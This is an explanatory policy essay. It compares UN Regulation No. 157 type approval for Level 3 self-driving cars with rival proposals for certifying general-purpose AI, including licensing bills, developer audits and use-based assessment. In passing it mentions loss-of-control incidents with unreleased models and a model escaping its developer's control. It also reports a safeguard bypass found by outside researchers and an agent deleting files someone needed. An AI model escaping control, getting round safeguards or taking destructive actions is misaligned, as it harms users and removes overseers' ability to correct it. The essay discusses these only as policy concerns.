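# What Level 3 vehicle type approval suggests for certifying general-purpose AI systems

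## Level 3 driving, type approval and general-purpose AI

In Level 3 type approval, a government authority decides before sale whether cars of a given design may drive themselves under stated conditions while the person in the driver's seat does something else. The rules are in UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in January 2021. It covers one kind of product, the Automated Lane Keeping System, which steers, accelerates and brakes on motorways and similar roads. The authority examines the design once, and its approval covers every vehicle the manufacturer builds to that design.

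Level 3 type approval is relevant beyond cars because it is a working example of advance approval for a machine that takes over a dangerous task from a person and relies partly on machine learning. Anyone who wants some form of certification for general-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots and software agents, might hope to borrow from it. Few authors have compared the two directly, though, and there is an obvious and large difference in scope, since general-purpose AI has no fixed job, unlike a lane-keeping system that does one job on one sort of road.

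### One motorway journey at Level 3

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the standards body SAE International. Neighbouring levels are easiest to tell apart by what the person has to do. The Star's *UN: Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves* (2024) gives the usual account. At Level 2 the car may steer and brake, but the driver must watch the traffic. At Level 3 the driver is not driving while the system is on, but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready to step in quickly within limited areas, and at Level 5 this is true everywhere.

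The legal line falls between Levels 2 and 3. In *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, because only at those levels can the machine perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Driver assistance has its own UN regulation, *UN Regulation No 171*, which the EU published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2024.

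Mondaq's *UN regulation on level 3 lane keeping system*, a legal summary, lists the conditions for switching on an approved Level 3 system. The driver must be in the seat, belted and available to take over. The system must have detected no failure in itself, and its data recorder must be working. The road must ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

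Once active, the system controls all the car's forward, backward and sideways movement, which the regulation calls the dynamic driving task. It holds the lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The original text sets that distance as speed multiplied by a minimum time gap. At 60 km/h, the gap is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If another car cuts in so sharply that gentle braking (below 5 metres per second squared) would not prevent a crash, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre. The driver can override the system at any time.

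As the car nears its exit, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take back control. The regulation classes the exit as a planned event because it is known in advance. If the driver was watching something on the car's own display, the display cuts out at once. The driver then takes the wheel and continues the journey manually. Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling off a truck would also trigger a transition demand, but the system would have no advance knowledge of them.

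If the driver does not respond to the request to take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre by itself, which can end with it stopping in its lane or, in newer systems, on the hard shoulder. A Level 2 driver would have been watching for the roadworks all along, while a Level 4 passenger could have slept through them. At Level 3, the safety of the design depends partly on a person whose attention was legitimately elsewhere a few seconds earlier.

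The regulation governs the vehicle and leaves drivers' conduct to each country's traffic law, which determines whether that driver may watch a film or answer email.

### How a type gets its approval

Type approval under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) starts with an application from the manufacturer or its authorised representative. The applicant submits, in triplicate, a description of the vehicle type with a documentation package that gives access to the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the car. Vehicles are of the same "type" if they do not differ in features that significantly influence the system's performance, or in the system's own characteristics and design. The manufacturer also provides a representative vehicle.

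That vehicle goes to a technical service, the testing organisation that works on the approval authority's behalf. Its engineers inspect the manufacturer's approach to safety, test the car on a track, and take it onto public roads. The inspection matters most for conditions that the tests do not cover. No test programme could stage every cut-in, downpour and sensor fault on a motorway, so for the rest the manufacturer has to persuade the technical service with documents and argument.

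The authority must grant approval if the type meets the technical requirements. Checking some of these, such as following distance, is mechanical. But the active system must also be free of "unreasonable risks" for the people in the car and everyone else on the road. Instruments can't measure that, so deciding whether a system meets this requirement takes a good deal of judgement.

The authority then assigns an approval number. It must notify the other countries that apply the regulation whenever it grants, refuses or withdraws an approval. Each car carries a mark consisting of a circle around the letter E and the number of the approving country, followed by the numbers of the regulation and the approval. Cars that can change lanes by themselves also get the letters "LC".

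The notification matters because of the treaty behind the regulation, a 1958 Geneva agreement on common vehicle rules and mutual recognition of approvals. In practice, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, a report from the news agency AFP, a country in the agreement accepts automated vehicles from another without further controls. One authority's decision can therefore open dozens of markets, and a country may have to admit cars that it had no part in examining. Some governments seem to want more of a say. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a proposal from the UN's working papers that would require an authority to inform its counterparts at least 30 days before it approves a vehicle, and give them that time to comment on how it had interpreted the rules.

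In the United States, by contrast, no federal agency approves a car design before sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, tests vehicles already on the market, investigates defects and can order recalls. The US, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 Agreement. All three belong to a second agreement, from 1998, under which countries develop common technical rules without recognising one another's approvals, which suits the US because it issues none.

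Under type approval, a manufacturer must satisfy the authority before it can sell a car. Under the American system of self-certification, the car goes on sale without prior approval, and the government has to find any fault. General-purpose AI is mostly closer to the American system, since developers generally run their own tests and make their own release decisions. This comparison slightly overstates the constraints on AI developers, because American carmakers certify against detailed federal standards and AI developers have few standards of comparable precision.

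### A narrow rule that widened

Regulation No. 157 was adopted and took effect quickly by the standards of treaty law. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, BASt, dates the first vote on the draft to March 2020 and final adoption to that June. The treaty record of the United Nations (2020) gives 24 June 2020 as the regulation's date and 22 January 2021 as its entry into force. The regulation applies widely partly because a regulation under the 1958 Agreement binds every party that does not notify its disagreement. The record lists 57 parties that apply this one, including the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia.

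*Reglamento n.o 157 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the original text as published in Spanish in the EU's official journal, applied only to passenger cars and capped the system at 60 km/h, which on a motorway limited its use to traffic jams. Its drafters described the speed limit as a first step.

In a second step in 2022, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in charge, raised the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes, as Wessling (2022) reported in *UN allows autonomous vehicles to drive up to 130 km/h*. Those changes took effect on 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists a proposal to add goods vehicles, with braking requirements for heavier vehicles, and the regulation's 2023 text covers both passenger and goods categories.

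Regulators more than doubled the speed limit within two years, a change they could reverse by lowering the number. The 2023 text still confines the system to roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a barrier divides the traffic, and this restriction removes whole classes of hazard.

The rules keep changing. The treaty record lists notices of amendments in every year from 2021 to 2026. In September 2026 the United Kingdom, also on behalf of Germany, proposed aligning the regulation's provisions on continued compliance of a manufacturer's safety management system with those for driver assistance.

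In June 2026 the World Forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, under both the 1958 and the 1998 agreements. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need audited safety management systems, credible test environments, continuous monitoring after deployment and on-board storage of safety-relevant data, and their systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft emphasized a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather than a single performance score. The new rules are much broader than Regulation No. 157, which remains in place, but they evidently keep much of its approach. UN News reported that they would enter into force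 in roughly a month, while François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, told AFP that he expected January 2027.

Guichard had earlier told The Star that settling the rules before the product arrived was normal in motoring, and that regulations for electric vehicles had been ready before those cars reached the market. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose AI, so any certification scheme would come after the product.

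### Neural networks inside an approved car

A lane-keeping system has to recognise vehicles and lane markings and anticipate what other drivers will do. Developers increasingly use neural networks for this work, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. ITF lists the functions that AI models perform in automated vehicles: locating the vehicle, understanding the scene, planning a path, controlling the car and interacting with the user. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, a survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), describes typical designs for predicting where other road users will go. One network might process a map seen from above, and another the recent movements of nearby traffic.

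It is hard to show that these networks are safe, because their behaviour depends on both their training data and the data they meet on the road. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently expect formal proofs of safety for systems this complex. Developers often start from a general-purpose model, pre-trained on broad data, and train it further for driving. Ullrich and colleagues argue that validating the starting model first does not help much, because the further training changes its internal weights and makes the earlier validation obsolete.

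Regulation No. 157 avoids this problem by assessing the whole car rather than the networks in it. The technical service judges how the car behaves, how the manufacturer designed it, and how the manufacturer manages its safety over its lifetime. The regulation's definitions have no term for a network. They treat software as digital data and instructions, which covers both trained networks and hand-written programs. They define sensor range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, whatever method it uses.

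Authorities approved Level 3 systems before researchers could explain what goes on inside their neural networks, which is encouraging for the certification of other AI. They could do this because the driving task was specific enough to check without that explanation. The checks still have gaps. ITF warns that rare situations are hard to test because data is scarce, and that manufacturers may tune their systems to pass known test scenarios. It recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

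### What makes an AI system general-purpose

General-purpose AI means a model or system that can do many kinds of task and is not built for a single application. The same model may draft contracts and debug programs. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. General-purpose AI differs from automotive AI in how it is used, but not always in the underlying technology. Ullrich and colleagues cite research that uses large language models, the kind behind chatbots, for the single task of predicting the paths of road users.

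It also matters whether the system can act or only produce text. With a chatbot, a person reads the text and decides what to do with it. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or the ability to run code, and to software that returns the result of each action to the model so that it can choose the next one. If a user wants to clear old files off a server, a chatbot can only provide instructions, while an agent with access to the server can delete the files, including ones that somebody needed, before anyone has checked what it is about to do.

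Someone who checks each chatbot answer before using it loosely resembles a Level 2 driver with eyes on the road, while someone who leaves an agent to work for an hour is closer to a Level 3 driver. But the agent has no agreed point, such as a motorway exit, at which it must return control to a person, unless its developer or user creates one.

Five features of Level 3 approval are candidates for reuse:

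- A confined operating domain fixes in advance the roads, speeds and other conditions in which the system may drive.
- An audited safety concept is the manufacturer's description of the measures that keep the system free of unreasonable risk, with and without faults, which an outside assessor then examines.
- Outside review before sale puts the tests in the hands of a technical service and the decision in the hands of an authority.
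- Recorded data, from an on-board store of events that include activations, transition demands and emergency manoeuvres in TÜV Rheinland's list, allow investigators to establish who was in control and when that changed.
- Control of software updates ties the approval to identified software, with a companion UN regulation on update management, No. 156, that entered into force on the same day in the treaty record of the United Nations (2020).

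## Four views of what could carry over to AI

People who argue about certifying general-purpose AI seldom mention lane-keeping systems. They compare AI with medicines, aircraft or finance, and occasionally with cars in general. But each of their positions implies that some of the five features of Level 3 approval would work for AI and others wouldn't.

Views fall roughly into four overlapping groups. Some people want an authority to approve each frontier model before release. Others think an assessor can certify only a particular use of a model, not the model itself. A third group would audit the developer and continue monitoring after release, and a fourth thinks certificates would be premature or harmful. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has at various times made arguments for three of the four. Most of the recent debate is American, since Congress had several rival bills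 before it by December 2026.

### Approval before release

Markus Anderljung and co-authors gave an early version of the case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that capabilities spread quickly once a model is out. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and enforcement measures that might include licences.

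Licensing had prominent backers that year. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for a licensing regime, lists OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, who both testified for licensing in the Senate. It also lists Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, whose framework made a licence conditional on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government later came to worry about overregulation and opposed the states that tried to regulate frontier AI.

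The view revived in 2026, with supporters arguing from the kind of harm at stake. When a chemical plant explodes, the law compensates victims through insurance, bonds and compensation funds. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion essay in Common Dreams, argues that these all assume someone can pay for the damage afterwards, which nobody can do for a catastrophe. Supporters conclude that the law has to act in advance, with licences, independent tests and a power to halt.

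The next premise is that developers can't make the decision themselves. Senator Adam Schiff of California blamed both the profit motive and competition, in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't, so even a company that wants to show restraint will find it hard to keep doing so.

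Certification also needs something specific to test for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He would require models above a threshold of computing power to undergo tests by a qualified third party.

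Finally, the test needs consequences. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) objected to an early government plan for reviewing models because review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. Amodei agrees on this point. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a model's release.

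This argument is strong partly because the tester would have so little to judge. Under Regulation No. 157, the technical service has to judge whether a car is free of unreasonable risk in general. Amodei's tester would only have to judge the risk in four areas, and wouldn't need a list of everything people might do with the model.

Supporters disagree about who should test AI systems and how strictly. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, as a full licensing regime. They rate a House draft, the SAFE AI Act, as stronger still because it would place government evaluators inside the companies. A third bill, the American AI Security Act, would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Its co-author, Representative Josh Gottheimer, thinks private testers lack the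 capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would rather have an industry-funded body with government oversight, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day or so.

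| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block release |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, in 30 days plus a possible 30 more | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations first |
| Hassabis's standards body | Technical experts under a majority-independent board | Nothing at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market |
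| Amodei's June proposal | A government agency or private bodies that it authorises | The government can block a model over any of the four dangers |

Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model anyway if the NSA misses its deadline. Under type approval, a carmaker cannot sell the car until the authority approves it, even if the authority is slow.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Martijn Rasser, 2026) comes closest to the UN system. It proposes a review agency with its own statute and, eventually, mutual recognition among allies, as the 1958 Agreement provides for cars. Judging by their published outlines, none of the proposals in the table has an equivalent.

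Others want binding rules without committing to a licence. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for government-set standards and compulsory independent audits, in a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). By then, Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

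Release may be too late to check, however. An unapproved car on a test track endangers few people, but an AI model can do damage from its developer's own servers before anyone has bought access to it. The coalition also complains in its letter that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before a company uses a model internally. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei's newer proposals, made by 30 November, also include risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. Anyone who copies type approval for AI would probably have to check earlier too, which is a large change because the authority would then supervise development as well as sale.

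Amodei's company has asked for much less than his essays do. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes a draft that Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. Because the government would bear the burden of proof, this is closer to an American vehicle recall than to type approval. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying, and predicted that it would keep opposing strong bills. That is a reason to doubt the company's support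 for approval before release, but it doesn't weaken Amodei's argument.

### What the comparison with medicines supports

Supporters of approval often cite the US Food and Drug Administration. A drug company must show by experiment that its product works and is acceptably safe, and the agency then decides whether the company may sell it. Hatheway contrasts this with AI, where developers test their systems in private and outside auditors rarely get the data and computing power they need.

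Drug companies run their own clinical trials, so the comparison is a little different from how she presents it when she writes that in other high-stakes industries "we don't rely on companies to evaluate their own risks". The trial results are credible because the FDA sets the framework for the trials and decides whether to approve the drug. In vehicle type approval, the technical service does much of the testing. So there are at least two ways to make a test credible, and AI developers use neither, since they mostly choose their own tests and judge their own results.

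Drug approval also gives some reason to think that opaque systems can be certified. Regulators have approved drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because trials showed how the drugs affected patients. The neural networks in Level 3 cars are a similar case.

The comparison is harder to sustain because the FDA approves a drug for a stated condition, at a stated dose, in a stated group of patients. American doctors may prescribe it for something else, but the agency hasn't vouched for that use. Researchers need that narrow definition to decide whom to recruit for a trial and what to measure. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the patient group. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about the harms among the reasons why approval would fit frontier AI badly if regulators applied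 it simplistically.

Drug approval also takes much longer than the proposed AI reviews. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and complains that this is too slow for the drugs AI will help to discover. Most proposals for AI reviews allow 30 to 60 days. A month may be enough to check for a known ability, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, but it isn't enough to watch for slow effects in a population, which is a good part of what drug trials are for.

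The example of medicines supports the first view on one point, that an authority can demand evidence and withhold permission without understanding how the product works internally. But it supports the second view on what the authority should approve.

### Certifying the use

Heidy Khlaaf (2023) makes the main case for assessing uses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits. She starts from the definition used in safety engineering, where safety means preventing a system from harming people, the environment or property. This is separate from whether the system does what its makers want. Khlaaf accuses AI researchers of confusing the two when they treat alignment, the effort to make AI act on human values, as safety.

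In her driving example, a designer might require a self-driving car to get into the correct lane before a turn. A car could do this every time and still run someone off the road. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

Khlaaf then turns to risk, which combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Both depend on where people use the system. One of her examples is an image classifier that screens for skin cancer and misses tumours on darker skin because its training data did not properly represent such patients. The same flaw would hardly matter in a program that sorts holiday photographs, so an assessor couldn't judge how dangerous the classifier was from its error rate alone.

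Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for anyone to assess the risks of them all, and points out that other industries never attempt such an assessment. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Being safe on a highway in clear weather does not qualify a self-driving system to drive on city roads or in a storm. Khlaaf concludes that a model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use, within an operating domain like those engineers already define for automated driving.

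Amodei and Khlaaf both appeal to aviation but reach opposite conclusions. Amodei treats the model as the aircraft. Khlaaf reserves that comparison for a model in a known job with known users. On her view, the model alone is more like an engine that could be fitted to a plane, a boat or a generator (the engine is not her own example). Regulation No. 157 fits her view here, because it assesses the whole car rather than its networks.

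Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a given harm, even when assessing one use at a time. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a relay fails because such parts fail at random. Software fails systematically because of its design, and a machine learning model is harder still to assess because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Many of the usual ways of building confidence in software, such as formal proofs and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to such models. A certificate for a single use would therefore rest on weaker evidence than one for a braking system.

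She wrote in March 2023, when the systems in question were chatbots and image generators. Her position is harder to defend today for two reasons.

Some dangers seem to belong to the model whatever its job. A model that can break into computer networks keeps that ability when it is used in a law office or a classroom, and a thorough assessment of the law office might never uncover it. Khlaaf could answer that the danger still depends on who has access and which tools the model can reach. That is true, and it is a reason to assess uses as well as the model, but it hardly justifies leaving the model out.

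The other question is who would do the assessments. Khlaaf has in mind users who had no part in developing the model. A hospital knows its patients far better than an AI company does, but it can't inspect the training data, and it may not learn when the model changes. American legislators have so far put more of the burden on developers. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier developers, would give the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools, according to Akul Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models but left them free to regulate how people use AI. Roughly, Washington would have overseen models and the states their use, which allowed for assessments like Khlaaf's without requiring them.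 The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### Auditing the developer

Much of Level 3 approval rests on the manufacturer's documents and argument, and supporters of the third view would build on that part. They want outsiders to examine how a developer manages safety and the case it makes for its model, and they want later problems to be reported. They consider a power to block models optional, or would reserve it for emergencies.

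Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. The company therefore concluded that developers should disclose their safety procedures, their tests and any critical incidents, so that the evidence could guide more precise laws. Anthropic later supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centred on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

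Disclosure alone relies on the company's own account, so the next step is to have someone else check it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they do what they do. If that is right, a tester who sees only a model's answers will learn less and less from them. An auditor who can also examine the developer's procedures, internal tests and past decisions has more evidence.

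The last step is to monitor the model after release. It will reach more people, and receive stranger requests, than any test team can anticipate, so some faults will appear only in use. If developers have to report these faults, everyone else has a chance to correct the rules.

The FRONTIER Act would turn this into law in tiers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to issue reports on transparency and incidents. A "large" developer, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Trahan, adds that a federal official would license the outside verifiers, and that developers would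 have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they deploy it.

The approach has wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both back disclosure and third-party audits. In *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, a supporter praises the bill for avoiding "one-size-fits-all mandates" and sparing smaller companies red tape. The UN's 2026 rules for fully automated driving take a similar approach to cars.

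The agreement may be so broad because an audit commits a developer to less than it seems to. An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. For a Level 3 car, that standard is the legal ban on unreasonable risk, which the manufacturer cannot change. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Hashim and colleagues note, there would be no binding federal safety standards, even though a revised version gives the government power to block dangerous models. The auditor would mostly check whether a company had kept promises it wrote itself, so a developer with a modest safety framework could pass every year. This is why the ARI coalition insisted that the government should set the standards and treated audits as an addition.

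The penalties look small too. The FRONTIER Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million. The *Common Dreams* essay, citing press reports, puts Anthropic's commitments to computing infrastructure at $518 billion or more over a decade. A company of that size could treat the fine as an ordinary business expense, though it might care more about the publicity.

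The third view could still be right, but this suggests that audits need a standard from outside the company. Once a law supplies one and lets the government act on a bad result, the third view differs from the first mainly in timing.

### The case against certifying now

The opponents of certification have less in common with each other than members of the other groups do. Some want the government to do less, and others want it to do far more.

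Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who worked on the Trump administration's AI strategy, makes the practical objection in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote it in June 2026, when the government had just forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market and OpenAI was restricting a new model to a few companies at the government's request. Ball called this a licensing regime in all but name, and said that nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. An official with no standard to apply can't safely approve anything, so every request is refused. He also doubted that the government had the expertise to write a good standard soon.

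Ball accepts that the dangers are real but objects to approval without criteria. Level 3 approval supports his objection, since the UN adopted its technical requirements before authorities approved cars. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, Michelle De Mooy (2026) makes a similar complaint but considers review before release reasonable in principle. As a remedy, she asks for published thresholds and fixed timelines. She cites export controls, where the government published limits such as the bit length of encryption but kept its assessment methods secret.

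*The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, a 2019 Axios article by Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, proposed certification as a way to bridge the gap while American regulators had no performance standards for automated vehicles. Developers would pass through stages of simulation and road tests, and a panel of outside experts would decide whether they could continue. Regulators therefore need not wait for performance standards before they start certifying. But Levine's proposal still required objective safety criteria for each stage, and it limited each licence to designated areas, speeds and conditions. An AI regulator would have to find substitutes for both the criteria and the limits.

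A deeper version of the objection is that legislators can't know enough to write good rules early. Amodei, explaining why Anthropic once held this view, cites Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators lack the information to settle complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks rules from 2023 might have created pointless paperwork for companies and missed the real dangers. But waiting for better information can also make a technology's effects harder to manage, and by June 2026 Amodei had decided that legislators should no longer wait.

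Another concern is that a certificate would mislead people. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. They say companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval," as quoted by Common Dreams. Khlaaf gave a related warning about the term "red teaming." In computer security, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, so buyers who know the term from computer security may assume the same rigour.

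Westover and Sheffield don't favor light regulation, though. They fear that a certificate would give cover to dangerous development. An opponent of all regulation could share their premise that the tests are too weak to rely on. That premise is a reason not to trust a pass, but it doesn't settle what to do instead, because it would support a ban about as well as it supports leaving companies alone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities.

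The economic objection is that fixed rules favour incumbents. An audit or a test campaign costs about the same whatever the developer's size, so it burdens small developers more. Most of the American proposals try to address this with size thresholds. The framework behind Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, covers only developers that build very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. Hassabis would exempt start-ups. But exemptions may not remove the incumbents' advantage. Hassabis told Axios that he expected companies to see being tested as "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". If he is right, customers will come to look for proof of testing, which exempt start-ups won't have.

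Large companies could also capture the regulator. Rasser answers that private companies already have influence. He writes that the June shutdown of Anthropic's models began after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. It is unclear whether any third party had checked the finding. An agency with published procedures is unlikely to be more open to private influence than this process was.

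Among the opponents, President Trump favours voluntary commitments. He signed a safety accord with the heads of six technology companies in September 2026 and has encouraged the industry to police itself. AP reports that he regards AI as critical to global competition and to the American stock market, so he sees delay as a serious harm. Companies can also revise a voluntary commitment in a week, while Congress needs years to change a law. Trump's June executive order created a framework for early government access to new models but did not authorise compulsory licensing. The government has been less consistent in practice, given the June shutdown and the White House's 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

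The theoretical case for liability is stronger than the case for voluntary promises. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it knows the model best. This answers Hayek's point about information. The SAFE AI Act includes a version of liability, making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. But no company can pay for a large enough catastrophe, which was the first view's starting premise. A company that expects to be bankrupt either way has little reason to spend more on prevention.

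Recall is the remaining alternative, and in one respect it suits AI better than cars. A car recall has to reach thousands of scattered vehicles, while a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. When the Commerce Department demanded a licence for foreign access to Anthropic's two models on 12 June, the company shut them down for everyone, and Fable 5 returned to the public 18 days later. But even a quick recall comes after the first harm, and recall doesn't work once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone may then have a copy.

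### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning AI systems and the people who check them. The five features of Level 3 approval are a convenient way to organize the disputed points.

Khlaaf's view depends on whether anyone can define and enforce limits on what a general-purpose system does. If a company certifies a model for drafting contracts, but the model will also write malicious code for any user who words the request cleverly, the certificate describes only how the company hopes the model will behave. Amodei's list of four dangers is an attempt to do without such limits, and it works only as long as the list is complete.

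The third view depends on an outsider being able to audit a developer's safety argument and reach a meaningful verdict. Westover and Sheffield would say that this isn't possible yet, because the argument has to cover what a model might do in the future and nobody knows how to establish that.

Approval before release depends more on the tests than on the argument. The views differ on who is competent and independent enough to run the tests, and on whether testers can find what matters in a month with a model. Gottheimer trusts the NSA to run them and Hassabis trusts a board of experts, while Ball doubts that the government has the staff to do it.

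Monitoring and liability both depend on harm leaving evidence. A car crash leaves a wreck at a particular time and place, and the data recorder can help show whether the driver or the system was in control. If an AI system gives thousands of people slightly bad advice, there may be no single event to report and no plaintiff who knows what happened. Opponents of certification who rely on courts need good records as much as regulators do.

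The first two views also depend on an approved system staying unchanged. The American AI Security Act would require a new review after a "substantial modification", and the FRONTIER Act would require a new report. Developers change their models often, and users change what a model can do by connecting it to new tools, so how often a new review or report would be required depends largely on what counts as substantial.

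## What the approved Level 3 cars have shown

Authorities have approved only a handful of Level 3 systems, and the two carmakers that sold one in Germany have since decided to drop theirs. The approvals show that a government can examine a self-driving system and reach a decision about it. It is much harder to say whether the decisions were right, because the cars have almost certainly not driven far enough for anyone to judge their safety from deaths alone.

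### The systems and their limits

Honda received the first approval, under Japan's national rules. In November 2020, two months before Regulation No. 157 took effect, the transport ministry approved its Traffic Jam Pilot for motorway congestion at up to about 50 km/h. From March 2021, Honda offered only 100 Legend sedans with the system, all on lease.

Germany's approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), granted the first approval under the UN regulation to Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021, according to Autovista24's *Mercedes-Benz gains type approval for L3 autonomous system* (2021). Mercedes planned to launch it in the first half of 2022. German traffic law had allowed Level 3 driving since 2017, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, so Level 3 driving was legal in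 Germany for more than four years before any Level 3 car was on sale there.

The original Drive Pilot worked only in heavy traffic and up to 60 km/h. In December 2024 the KBA extended the approval to 95 km/h in flowing traffic (TÜV Rheinland, *Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*, 2024). The car must be in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle, with the outside temperature above 4°C. The new limit is still well below the 130 km/h that the regulation has permitted since January 2023.

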